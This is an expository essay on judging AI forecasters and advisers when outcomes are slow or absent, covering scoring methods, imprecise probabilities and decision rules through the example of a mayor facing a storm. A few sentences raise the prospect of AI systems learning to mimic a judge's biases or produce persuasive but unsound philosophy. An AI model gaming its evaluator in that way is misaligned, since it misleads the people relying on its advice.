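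People gave that system its articles and told it what a good question looks like, but the mayor needs an adviser who notices what she left out. The evidence that AI can do this is mixed but getting stronger. Without guidance, the earlier models that Zhang and Coston tested pointed out the problem with the child-welfare records in 17% of their answers, compared with 80% for the newer ones. A tester could set a similar trap for the mayor's adviser by mentioning the nursing home only in a long list of the town's buildings, then checking whether the AI asks about it. This would test only for omissions that the tester had thought of.

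## Judging answers to questions that never resolve

The mayor also has questions that no tide gauge will ever settle for her, and they escape scoring for different reasons:

- Will the sea top a new wall in the next 50 years? Somebody will find out, but long after she has to decide whether to build it.
- Was last year's evacuation a success? Everyone survived, but a third of the town refused to leave, so the answer depends on what "success" means.
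- Would anyone have died last year if the town had stayed? A researcher can replay a simulated world, but nobody can replay that night.
- May she force a competent resident onto a bus for the resident's own good? People disagree about the answer and also about what would show that an answer is right.

Researchers have proposed several substitutes for the missing outcome. Each works only as far as the substitute tracks the truth.

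### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, have forecasters predict each other. For last year's storm, the method would work like this:

1. Recruit forecasters with strong records and split them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Ask everyone how many people would have died without the evacuation.
3. Find the median answer of each team.
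4. Pay each forecaster more the closer their answer is to the other team's median.

A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and look for the truth can do no better than to look for it too. But forecasters can also agree on answers other than the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modeling. In each case they agree, so all three win the prize. The remedy is to include at least one person the others know is diligent.

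The method also discourages forecasters from using information the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams miss very little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. That reply wouldn't hold for two teams made of copies of one language model, because the copies would tend to miss the same articles and agree on mistakes.

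In an experiment with 1,284 people and ten short-term questions, researchers promised some participants prizes for accuracy and others for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group had no reason to be accurate. Median scores on the main measure of error (lower is better) were −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for matching and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, matching did slightly worse than accuracy prizes (p = 0.03). *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this was not quite reciprocal scoring, because participants predicted the forecasts of a separate panel rather than one another's. The panel's own prizes depended on real outcomes, which unresolvable questions don't have.

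The researchers then used the method on questions without answers. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 Covid policies would save. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths, which did resolve. Their pooled median for 2021 was 110,212, but the US had already reported almost 317,000 by late September. Careful forecasters scored in this way can therefore be far off together, though this doesn't show that the policy ranking was wrong. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though usually not very different from it.

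### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a different method in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer then earns:

ln(actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose 40% of residents say that last year's evacuation saved lives, but the predicted share was 25%. That answer scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. The opposite answer, with an actual share of 60% and a predicted share of 75%, scores −0.22. A second part of the score rewards residents for predicting the shares accurately.

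The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A resident who thinks the evacuation saved lives will expect that view to be more common than residents in general predict, and will therefore expect an honest answer to score best. Karger and colleagues cite later work in which Prelec's method made people more honest in online surveys.

Honest answers can still be wrong, even when everyone agrees on them. A later version of the idea tries to pick out the correct answer. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. "No" is therefore more common than people predicted, and the method correctly selects it. This works when a minority knows both the answer and the mistake that others will make. On a moral question,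 however, an opinion could be more common than predicted merely because people usually hide it.

### Borrowing an answer from a market

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen suggested in 2023 that a prediction market could use its own final report to settle. Traders take turns stating probabilities, and after each report a random draw decides whether the market closes. Once it closes, the market pays nearly all traders according to how close they came to the final probability, and pays the last few a flat fee. Later traders have seen the earlier reports and may know more, so the final report is a reasonable stand-in for the truth. But the scheme depends on traders expecting one another to be honest. If they all expect the market to close at 90%, they can profit by reporting 90% whether or not that probability is right.

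An ordinary market's current price can also serve as the answer, without waiting for the outcome. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small language models this way because a single outcome is a noisy training signal that often rewards an overconfident forecast more than a perfect one. Levy tested the effect of this noise on arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. Instead of each answer, the model saw the result of a random yes-or-no draw, with the answer as the percentage chance of a "yes". In one run it learned nearly as well as from the exact answers, and in another it did little better than a model with no useful data.

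Levy then used the prices of 512 heavily traded questions on Polymarket. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up closer to the market prices than Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much larger model. This shows success at predicting events only where the prices are accurate, which they are largely because traders lose money when the outcome goes against them. Market prices could therefore help with a question that resolves in a few years, but a market about last year's storm would have no outcome to make traders lose money for being wrong.

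### Predicting a more trusted judge

Ozzie Gooen proposes predicting what a slower, more expensive and more trusted evaluator would conclude. Suppose the mayor has 200 hard questions about who should get a seat on the first bus. The AI predicts how a panel of doctors, residents and an ethicist would answer each after a day's discussion. The panel then discusses only ten, chosen at random after the AI has answered, and the AI's score on those ten indicates how far to trust its other 190 predictions. Unlike a market price, this method works even for moral questions, provided the mayor trusts the panel.

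Forecasters already use versions of this to settle disputed terms. One tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, and *Introducing LEAP* describes a survey question on whether AI progress will be slow, moderate or rapid. Respondents predict what share of the panel will choose each scenario in December 2030. A commenter objected that such answers may not be probabilities, because "30% for rapid progress" could mean a 30% chance that the whole panel chooses it or near-certainty that 30% of the panel will.

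To score well, a forecaster scored against a judge's answers also has to predict the judge's mistakes. If the mayor's panel tends to favor the person with the most articulate relatives, the AI will score best by favoring that person too.

### Testing a model that knows only the past

A researcher could train a model only on text from before 1975, ask it to forecast events over the following 50 years, and score its forecasts immediately. This backtest would test long-range forecasting against real outcomes.

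Answers could leak into this test, as they can into any backtest. The test would also draw on a single history. If the model failed to foresee the collapse of the Soviet Union, it might miss 50 related questions at once, and those misses should count as little more than one mistake. The track record would also be that of a model trained on much less text than the one the mayor consults. The approach could extend to ethics, by checking whether a model trained on 18th-century text came to condemn slavery, but that check would rely on people today as the trusted judge.

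### Checking answers against each other

A tester can also compare a forecaster's answers with one another, without waiting for an outcome. If an AI gives a 50% chance that the sea will top the wall and a 60% chance that it won't, at least one answer is wrong.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure such errors by the profit that a bettor could make whatever happened. For an event and its opposite, with stated probabilities a and b, the guaranteed profit is:

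−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This value is zero when a and b add up to 1. Answers of 50% and 60% miss that total by ten points and give 0.010. Answers of 89% and 1% miss it by the same amount but give 0.057, because an error near certainty is more serious.

The researchers ran ten kinds of check on about a dozen forecasters built on models from 2024, then compared the results with Brier scores on questions that had resolved. The most informative check concerned conditional probabilities. If there is a 30% chance that a storm hits and a 50% chance of a flood if it does, the chance of both has to be 15%. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions written from news articles, so less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. Checking that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to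 100% was much less useful, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 on the same two sets of questions.

The correlation of 0.92 is the highest of 40 in the paper, so chance probably inflated it, but the same check also did well in its three other tests. General ability explains some of the pattern, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. But ability may not explain the whole pattern, because errors on a test of college-level knowledge correlated with the same Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38.

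Consistency is a poor target for training, however. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to make them agree, the answers became more consistent on the rules they had used but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster who always says 50% passes seven of the ten checks. More generally, an AI that wrongly believes a three-meter sea wall is four meters high could give perfectly consistent answers and still tell the mayor to stay. Consistency checks can therefore reveal that a forecaster is bad, but passing them doesn't show that it is good. The researchers have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, and the outcomes will give a better idea of how well consistency predicts accuracy over several years.

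### Whether a good short-term record earns trust on long-term questions

If the mayor relies on a forecaster's record on short-term questions that did resolve, she could easily miss a disagreement that decides whether she should build a higher wall. Suppose one AI puts the chance that the sea will top her wall in any one year at 1%, and another correctly puts it at 2%. Their expected Brier scores on one-year questions differ by just 0.0001, and a tester would need about 3,100 independent questions for that gap to be twice its standard error. But if the risk stays the same each year, their answers imply a 39% and a 64% chance of a flood within 50 years.

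Practicing on short-term questions may even teach forecasters bad habits. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) suggests that forecasters could learn from these questions that things change more slowly than people expect, then apply that lesson to longer horizons where it fails. Long-term questions also give them few chances to discover and correct the mistake.

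The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought superforecasters together with experts on threats to humanity from June to October 2022 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*). The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Although they had months to persuade each other, few changed their minds.

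By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Participants' short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't favor either side of the extinction dispute.

This doesn't prove that forecasting skill fades with time. Accurate forecasters could disagree about extinction and still be better as a group than inaccurate ones at long-range questions. The test was also weak, because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule of predicting no change.

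### Repeated underestimates of AI progress

The tournament's forecasters did differ on AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
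| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters have kept underestimating AI progress. Alexander recalls that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and people had solved only one. In September an OpenAI model solved a second, about the equations of fluid flow, as Scientific American reported. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude solved a third by proving the Riemann hypothesis.

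*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for such a result was about 2054. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. He expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He thinks he gave too little weight to the possibility that a recent acceleration would last.

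Alexander writes that some experts don't think there is a problem, because good forecasters also miss unlikely events. If forecasters are well calibrated, one in 20 of the events they give a 5% chance will happen. Critics remember the one that happened and forget the other 19. This is a good defense of any single forecast, including the one about the Millennium Problems.

Bad luck is a less convincing explanation for the whole series. If the four results in the table were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. They were not independent, because faster progress in general would make all of them more likely. But even if they were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four could not exceed the chance of the least likely one, 2.3%. For the experts, the same limit is 8.6%, so their record is easier to attribute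 to bad luck.

Some forecasts have also overestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a coding benchmark on which some people expected a score near 90% by the end of 2025, but the best systems scored around 80%. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output so far.

Disputed wording can also make a forecast look better or worse. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve "or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Problem by 2040. The Riemann proof clearly meets that condition. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to be "operating independently" and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge says he guided Claude through part of the work, so the proof might not meet Metaculus'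 criteria even after publication.

The underestimates give the mayor a reason to distrust superforecasters about the speed of AI progress, but a weaker reason to distrust them about its dangers. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but someone who correctly predicts when powerful AI will arrive can still be wrong about what it will do.

### Learning philosophy and strategy without an answer key

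Mathematics has an advantage over philosophy because computers can check its proofs. Alpöge announced the Riemann proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of computer-checkable text. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own machine checks finished without errors the next day, long before anyone could have read it all. A developer can use such checks to reward a model for correct proofs millions of times. Levy places forecasting in a "gray zone of verifiability", because the answers eventually arrive. No program can check whether the mayor may force a resident onto a bus, and a developer would have to wait 50 years for the single result of a 50-year strategy.

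Some people think AI will become far better at achieving goals than at judging which goals are worth achieving. If training improves whatever the developer can check, a model may learn to produce philosophy that merely sounds right. Human raters can give feedback on answers that can't be checked, but they may reward arguments for being persuasive rather than correct.

One reply is that human philosophers make progress without an answer key, by finding contradictions, hidden assumptions and counterexamples. People often agree that an argument fails even when they disagree about its conclusion. A model can practice finding such flaws. This feedback is useful but limited, because several incompatible moral views may remain after every known objection has been considered.

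Another reply is that skills learned on checkable questions carry over to ones that can't be checked. But the long-range evidence for this is limited, because Chandak and colleagues could check their trained model's forecasts for events up to 2028 only for coherence, not for truth.

Better forecasts of the next few years may be enough to guide strategy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that better forecasts would be hugely valuable even if they improved only for the next one to five years. The mayor could build her wall in stages and check the AI's sea-level forecasts before paying for each one. That works as long as the early stages don't commit her to a mistake, such as building thousands of homes behind a wall that will eventually be too low.

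She can't break up the question about the resident in this way, but she can ask the AI about a poor tenant in one conversation and a rich hotel owner in another, with everything else the same. If it would force only the tenant onto the bus, she has found a fault in its moral judgment without knowing the right answer.

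## Whether deep uncertainty calls for a precise probability

An AI may have too little evidence to settle on a probability, even for a question that will be resolved by morning. Suppose a storm stronger than any on record is heading for a town. One weather model gives a 2% chance of a flood, another gives 15%, and nobody knows which to trust. This is deep uncertainty, which means the evidence isn't enough to determine the possible outcomes or their probabilities. If the mayor insists on one number, her AI might average the two and say 8.5%. An AI that had studied 10,000 similar storms, 850 of which caused floods, would also say 8.5%. The two forecasts would get the same score, but people disagree about whether the first AI should have given a single number.

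In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", which people can measure, from "uncertainty", which they can't. Champagne makers don't know which bottles will burst, but they know roughly what share will, so they can treat the breakage as a fixed cost. The founder of a new kind of business has no record of similar businesses from which to estimate the chance of success. In the same year, John Maynard Keynes argued that not every probability has a numerical value, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts. He later gave the price of copper in twenty years' time as one example.

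Statisticians such as Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage thought that people's choices between bets reveal how probable they think any event is. If the mayor would rather bet on a flood than on drawing a red ball from an urn in which 5% of the balls are red, she must think a flood more than 5% likely. A tester can change the share of red balls until she no longer cares which bet she gets, and that share is her credence, even for an event that has never happened.

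### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that this method can't handle. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and you make two choices:

- $100 if the ball is red, or $100 if it is black
- $100 if it is red or yellow, or $100 if it is black or yellow

Many people choose red over black, and then choose "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Each time, they pick the bet whose chances they know (one in three, then two in three). But the first choice implies that P(red) > P(black). The second implies that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and therefore that P(black) > P(red), so no single probability for black fits both choices.

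A range of probabilities does fit these choices. The chance of black could be anything from zero to two-thirds, and someone who judges each bet by its worst case will compare 1/3 with 0 in the first choice and 2/3 with 1/3 in the second. Ellsberg reported that some sophisticated people stuck to their choices after seeing the conflict, so the pattern isn't just carelessness, though it could still be a mistake.

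### A range in place of a number

An imprecise credence is a belief represented by a set or range of probabilities. The survey chapter *Imprecise Probabilities* mentions that it can be pictured as a group of avatars who each have precise probabilities and update separately on new evidence. The set need not include every probability between its lowest and highest. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) imagine finding a coin near a factory whose coins land heads either a quarter or three-quarters of the time. A belief about that coin might consist of just those two probabilities.

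The philosopher James Joyce thinks that thin evidence can make a precise credence unreasonable, and his 2010 paper *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* is a standard statement of this view. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, explains his argument with two coins. You know that one is fair, and everybody agrees that your credence in heads should be 50%. You know only that the other's chance of heads is between 5% and 95%. On Joyce's view, saying 50% for this coin too would be acting as if you had a reason to rule out the other chances.

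People who favor precision can answer that 50% is the average of the possible chances, and that the coins differ in how your credence should respond to new tosses. After nine heads in ten tosses, your credence in heads should still be 50% for the fair coin. For the mystery coin, it should rise to about 82% if you began by treating all the chances from 5% to 95% as equally likely. How easily a precise credence changes can therefore reflect how much evidence it is based on.

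But "equally likely" can mean different things. Suppose the mayor's AI knows only that between one in 10 and one in 200 storms of this kind flood the town. If it spreads its belief evenly over the chances from 0.5% to 10%, the average chance is 5.25%. If it spreads its belief evenly over the values of N in "one in N", from 10 to 200, the average chance is 1.6%. The mayor evacuates above 5%, so whether the town leaves would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

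### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that ranges fail as a guide to action. Suppose an engineer thinks the chance of a hidden crack in the sea wall is between 10% and 80%, and cares only about money. A colleague tells her that he will offer her two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A: she loses $10 if the wall is cracked and wins $15 if it is sound.
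- Bet B: she wins $15 if the wall is cracked and loses $10 if it is sound.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Bet A is worth taking by itself if the chance of a crack is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so somebody with a precise credence will take at least one bet. The engineer's range runs from well below 40% to well above 60%, so many rules for acting on ranges let her refuse A and then B, giving up the guaranteed $5.

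Elga considers several repairs. The bettor could bet as if the probability were the midpoint, 45%. But evidence too thin to justify believing exactly 45% also seems too thin to justify betting at exactly 45%. Or she could plan to accept B whenever she has refused A. Elga objects that B offers her the same gains and losses whether or not she was offered A, so it is hard to see why refusing A should require her to accept B.

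Isaac Levi, a leading defender of ranges, accepted that refusing both bets can be rational. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* disputes both Elga's principle and his claim that only precise probabilities satisfy it. An engineer can also pass Elga's test with a range if she judges every option by its worst expected value and looks ahead. She would refuse either bet alone, because the worst expected values are −$5 for Bet A and −$7.50 for Bet B. But if she already held A, she would take B, because the two together guarantee her $5 in total. Foreseeing this, she takes A. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) lists his remark about one such worst-case rule among the errors in his paper. His argument still counts against permissive rules, but it doesn't rule out every way of acting on a range.

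### Evidence that widens a belief

Roger White raised a different objection in 2010, which the wall example can also illustrate. Somebody who knows whether the wall is cracked writes the true answer ("cracked" or "sound") on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side. He paints over the coin so that the engineer can read the words but can't tell heads from tails, and then tosses it. Before she looks, her credence in heads is exactly 50%.

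If the coin shows "cracked", it landed heads only if the wall is cracked, so her credence in heads must match her credence in a crack and widens to 10–80%. If it shows "sound", her credence in heads widens to 20–90%. She therefore knows before looking that her precise credence in heads will become vague, whichever word she sees. Someone with a precise credence of 45% in a crack would move to either 45% or 55% for heads, and these average to the original 50%.

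Joyce replies that the toss is no longer an ordinary one. Once she sees the word, "heads" amounts to a claim about the wall, and she knows very little about the wall. This explains the widening, but it has an awkward consequence for the worst-case rule. Suppose someone offers her a bet before she looks that wins $12 on heads and loses $10 on tails. The bet is worth $1 on average. If she has to look before deciding, she will refuse it whichever word she sees, so she would pay up to a dollar not to look.

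### Why a range can't have a proper score

With a proper scoring rule, an AI that believes 8.5% does best by saying 8.5%. It is natural to want a score that likewise rewards an AI for saying "2% to 15%" when that is what it believes. Three simple ways of extending the Brier score (lower is better) show the difficulty:

- Average the scores of the two ends. The range gets 0.841 if the town floods and 0.011 if it doesn't. A plain 8.5% gets 0.837 and 0.007, which is better either way.
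- Score whichever end turns out closer to the truth. The AI can then answer "0% to 100%" to every question and get a perfect record.
- Score the midpoint. The range gets the same score as 8.5%, and "0% to 100%" gets the same score as 50%, so the AI has no reason to report its range honestly.

More complicated formulas don't help. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous score whose values are ordinary numbers can be strictly proper for ranges. Schoenfield's proof of a related result illustrates why. It compares the range with the single forecast that gets the same score if the town floods. If the range scores better on a dry night, nobody should ever give that single forecast, even with excellent evidence for it. If the range scores worse, nobody should ever give the range. To avoid ruling out either one, the score must treat them equally on a dry night too.

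Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler set out the assumptions behind such results. The first two are that inaccuracy is a number that depends only on the belief and the outcome, and that similar beliefs are similarly inaccurate. The third is that if one belief is rational in terms of accuracy, so is any other that is at least as accurate whatever happens. The last is that a rational person considers her own belief the *only* one that is rational in those terms. These assumptions can't all hold if beliefs may be ranges. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would drop the last one and let her accept that other beliefs are rational too. Ranges can then be scored, but given a few further conditions that any sensible score should meet, every range gets exactly the same score as some single number inside it.

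They don't think this defeats the case for ranges, which was always about evidence rather than accuracy. In their example, Alison is a historian who knows that President Chester Arthur had mutton chops. Bill believes it too, but only because he thinks every 19th-century president had them. His belief is as accurate as Alison's, but hers rests on far better evidence. Schoenfield concludes that if rationality is only about the pursuit of accuracy, it can't require a range for the mystery coin. This leaves open the possibility that rationality involves more than accuracy and does require a range.

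Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, get around the problem by involving the person who will use the forecast. In a simple version, the AI reports 2% to 15%, and the mayor then draws a random weight. If the draw puts 25% of the weight on the low end and 75% on the high end, she acts on 11.75%, and the AI is scored on that number. The AI doesn't know the weight in advance, so it has to get both ends right. If it did know, it could report just the number the mayor was going to use. The scheme depends on the AI weighing its own range the way the mayor's draw dictates, and she may not want to act on a random number on the night of a storm.

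### What this means for an AI trained on single numbers

A developer who trains an AI on single probabilities gives it no direct reason to say whether 8.5% came from 10,000 storms or from two models that disagree. Asking for a range as well won't help if the developer scores the range for accuracy in the usual way. A tester can partly solve this problem by also scoring the AI's updated forecasts as evidence arrives. When the first measurements of the storm come in, an AI relying on two conflicting models should move a long way from 8.5%, and one relying on the 10,000 storms should usually move less. The tester can use ordinary scores on the later forecasts to check whether each moved by the right amount.

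Researchers sometimes require a model to answer with a precise probability. The prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) requires a language model to give a probability "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES" and to use the base rate if it can't answer. Another version also asks the model to rate its confidence in that probability from 0 to 1. This rating could be very informative to a decision-maker, but no single outcome could show that it was wrong.

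Other work gets ranges from the model's internal probabilities. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) represents the model's uncertainty as a set of probability distributions and adds a rule for when to commit to an answer.

Ranges for *quantities* don't face the same problem. If an AI says there is a 90% chance that the water will peak between 2 and 3 meters, it has given a precise probability for a range of heights. A standard score takes the width of the range and adds, for a 90% range, 20 times the distance by which the outcome missed it. If the water reaches 3.2 meters, the score is 1 + 20 × 0.2, or 5 (lower is better). *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) uses this score and also checks how often the true answer falls inside the range. It builds each range by adding a model's most probable values until their combined probability passes the target.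 The models' ranges were too narrow. A mayor should not confuse the two kinds of range, because a good record on water heights doesn't show that "2% to 15%" was a sensible estimate of the chance of a flood.

### Deciding with a range of 2% to 15%

The mayor still has to give an order tonight. As before, evacuating costs 2 million dollars and a flood costs 40 million, so staying has an expected cost of 0.8 to 6 million. The table compares four rules for acting on the range, first with a flood loss of 40 million and then with a loss of 14 million. "Regret" is how much more an option costs, on average, than the best option at the same probability.

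| Rule | Flood loss of 40 million | Flood loss of 14 million |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest worst-case expected cost | Evacuate (2 against 6) | Evacuate (2 against 2.1) |
| Smallest possible regret | Evacuate (1.2 against 4) | Stay (0.1 against 1.72) |
| Act on the midpoint, 8.5% | Evacuate (2 against 3.4) | Stay (1.19 against 2) |
| Any option that is best at some probability in the range | Either | Either |

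At 40 million, every rule that gives an answer favors evacuating, so she doesn't need to choose between them. At 14 million they conflict. Under the worst-case rule, she would spend 2 million to avoid an expected cost of anywhere from 0.28 million to 2.1 million. Her decision would also depend on the exact upper end of the range. If the AI had given 14% instead of 15%, the highest expected cost of staying would be 1.96 million, and under the same rule she would stay. An AI that is unsure of the probability is unlikely to be sure that its upper limit is 15% and not 14%, so the rule still requires more precision than the AI is likely to have.

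The permissive rule in the last row most accurately reflects what the evidence supports, but it is the least useful to someone who has to decide. It does show that more forecasting of the same kind won't settle the matter, so she must decide on some other ground, such as how much risk the town has agreed to accept.

With the partial evacuation, she might not have to choose a decision rule. Moving the nursing home and the lowest streets costs 0.5 million, and a flood would then cause a loss of 10 million, so the expected cost is between 0.7 and 2 million. That is less than the expected cost of staying at every probability in the range, and less than that of a full evacuation at every probability below 15%.

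### What precision is worth

The best evidence for giving exact numbers comes from forecasting tournaments. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into coarser categories that match everyday expressions of likelihood, including some recommended to intelligence analysts. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. Friedman and colleagues conclude that explicit probabilities are justified even in a field as complex as world politics, contrary to the common view that they add only arbitrary detail to foreign policy debates.

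Vague words can also do damage that a score doesn't capture. Friedman and colleagues cite the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, whose chances the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called "fair". Sixteen years later, the American general David Gray still regretted not insisting on figures, because he believed people had misunderstood the word.

This is strong evidence against replacing "8%" with "very unlikely", especially for a mayor whose threshold is 5%, since the same words might be used for 3%. It is weaker evidence against ranges, because rounding discards part of what the forecaster reported, whereas "8.5%, but anything from 2% to 15% is defensible" keeps the number and adds information about it. That information may even make combined forecasts more accurate. Lyon (2017) proposes treating people's credences as vague when combining them, and presents data suggesting that this can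 help.

The result also does not clearly extend to unprecedented situations. The tournament's questions all resolved, and most had some history that forecasters could use, such as how often similar governments had fallen. The study shows that the fine detail in such forecasts is informative on average. For a storm stronger than any on record, the detail in "8.5%" comes only from averaging two numbers. Still, the tournament's forecasters presumably also felt that many of their numbers were guesses, and those guesses turned out to be more accurate than the rounded versions. That is a reason for the AI to state a best guess even when it feels arbitrary, as long as it also says what the guess is based on.

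### Plans that don't need a forecast

For decisions like the sea wall, which has to last for 50 years, Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed a method called robust decision making. It puts off the question of probabilities for as long as possible:

1. Start with a plan, such as a four-meter wall.
2. Simulate it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, with different sea levels, storms and numbers of people living behind the wall.
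3. Find the conditions under which it fails. Perhaps it does badly only if the sea rises quickly *and* the town doubles in size.
4. Change the plan to deal with those conditions, for example by laying foundations that could carry a higher wall later, and test it again.
5. Ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be for the change to be worth its cost.

If the stronger foundations cost 3 million and would save 100 million in the bad futures, they are worth building whenever the chance of those futures is above 3%. The council then only has to agree on whether the chance is above 3%, which may be much easier than agreeing on a precise probability. An AI could be very useful here without being a good forecaster, because running simulations and inventing better plans are different skills from forecasting. But somebody still has to decide which futures to simulate, and a plan can look robust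 because nobody thought of a future in which it fails.

Some philosophers think the problem extends far beyond sea walls. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about the long-run effects of what we do. The mayor's order tonight will change who meets whom, and so perhaps which children are born, but she has no reason to expect these effects to be good rather than bad. Greaves thinks the mayor can ignore them. The wall is a harder case because the mayor has real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. It might keep the town prosperous for a century, or it might attract thousands of families to a place that the sea will eventually submerge.

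Suppose the wall will save about 10 lives in the next 50 years, but its later effects could be anything from 1,000 lives lost to 1,000 saved in expectation, depending on which probabilities in the AI's range she uses. The total then runs from 990 lost to 1,010 saved, so the 10 lives barely change the range. Under the permissive rule, neither building the wall nor leaving it unbuilt is a mistake. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* that this rule may not even let us say that a donation to prevent malaria is better than one that grants wishes to sick children, once we count all the indirect effects. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that many consequences are ones nobody has thought of, and concludes that impartial concern for everyone's welfare may give us no reason to prefer any action to another.

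These arguments depend on probability ranges, so people who reject ranges can resist them. A July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum dismisses DiGiovanni's worry for this reason. The post summarizes Elga's paper *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* and has the same title. But even if Elga is right that the mayor must have some precise credence about the next thousand years, he hasn't told her which one. Somebody at 50.1% would build the wall and somebody at 49.9% would not, and neither could give the other a reason to change. She might do better to set aside the effects she can't assess and count the 10 lives, although anyone who thinks that all effects matter equally will ask why she may ignore some of them. An AI that always gives a number would hide this difficulty from her, because it would give a figure for the far future as readily as for the time of tomorrow's high tide.

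### Saying "I don't know" after an AI has answered

An adviser who always has an answer may also affect how willing the mayor is to admit that she doesn't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also ask an AI, and the researchers had chosen questions that it almost always got wrong.

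In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In the second, which used prewritten wrong answers from the same AI, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without the AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right by themselves. In the experiment that measured confidence without money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

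In one experiment, financial incentives helped a little. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, and these participants were reminded of this at every question. The share of declined questions rose from 32% to 41% without the AI, and from 2% to 8% with it. By those figures, the average participant with the AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without it. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it now does in many search engines, people declined 1% of the time without the incentives and 7% with them.

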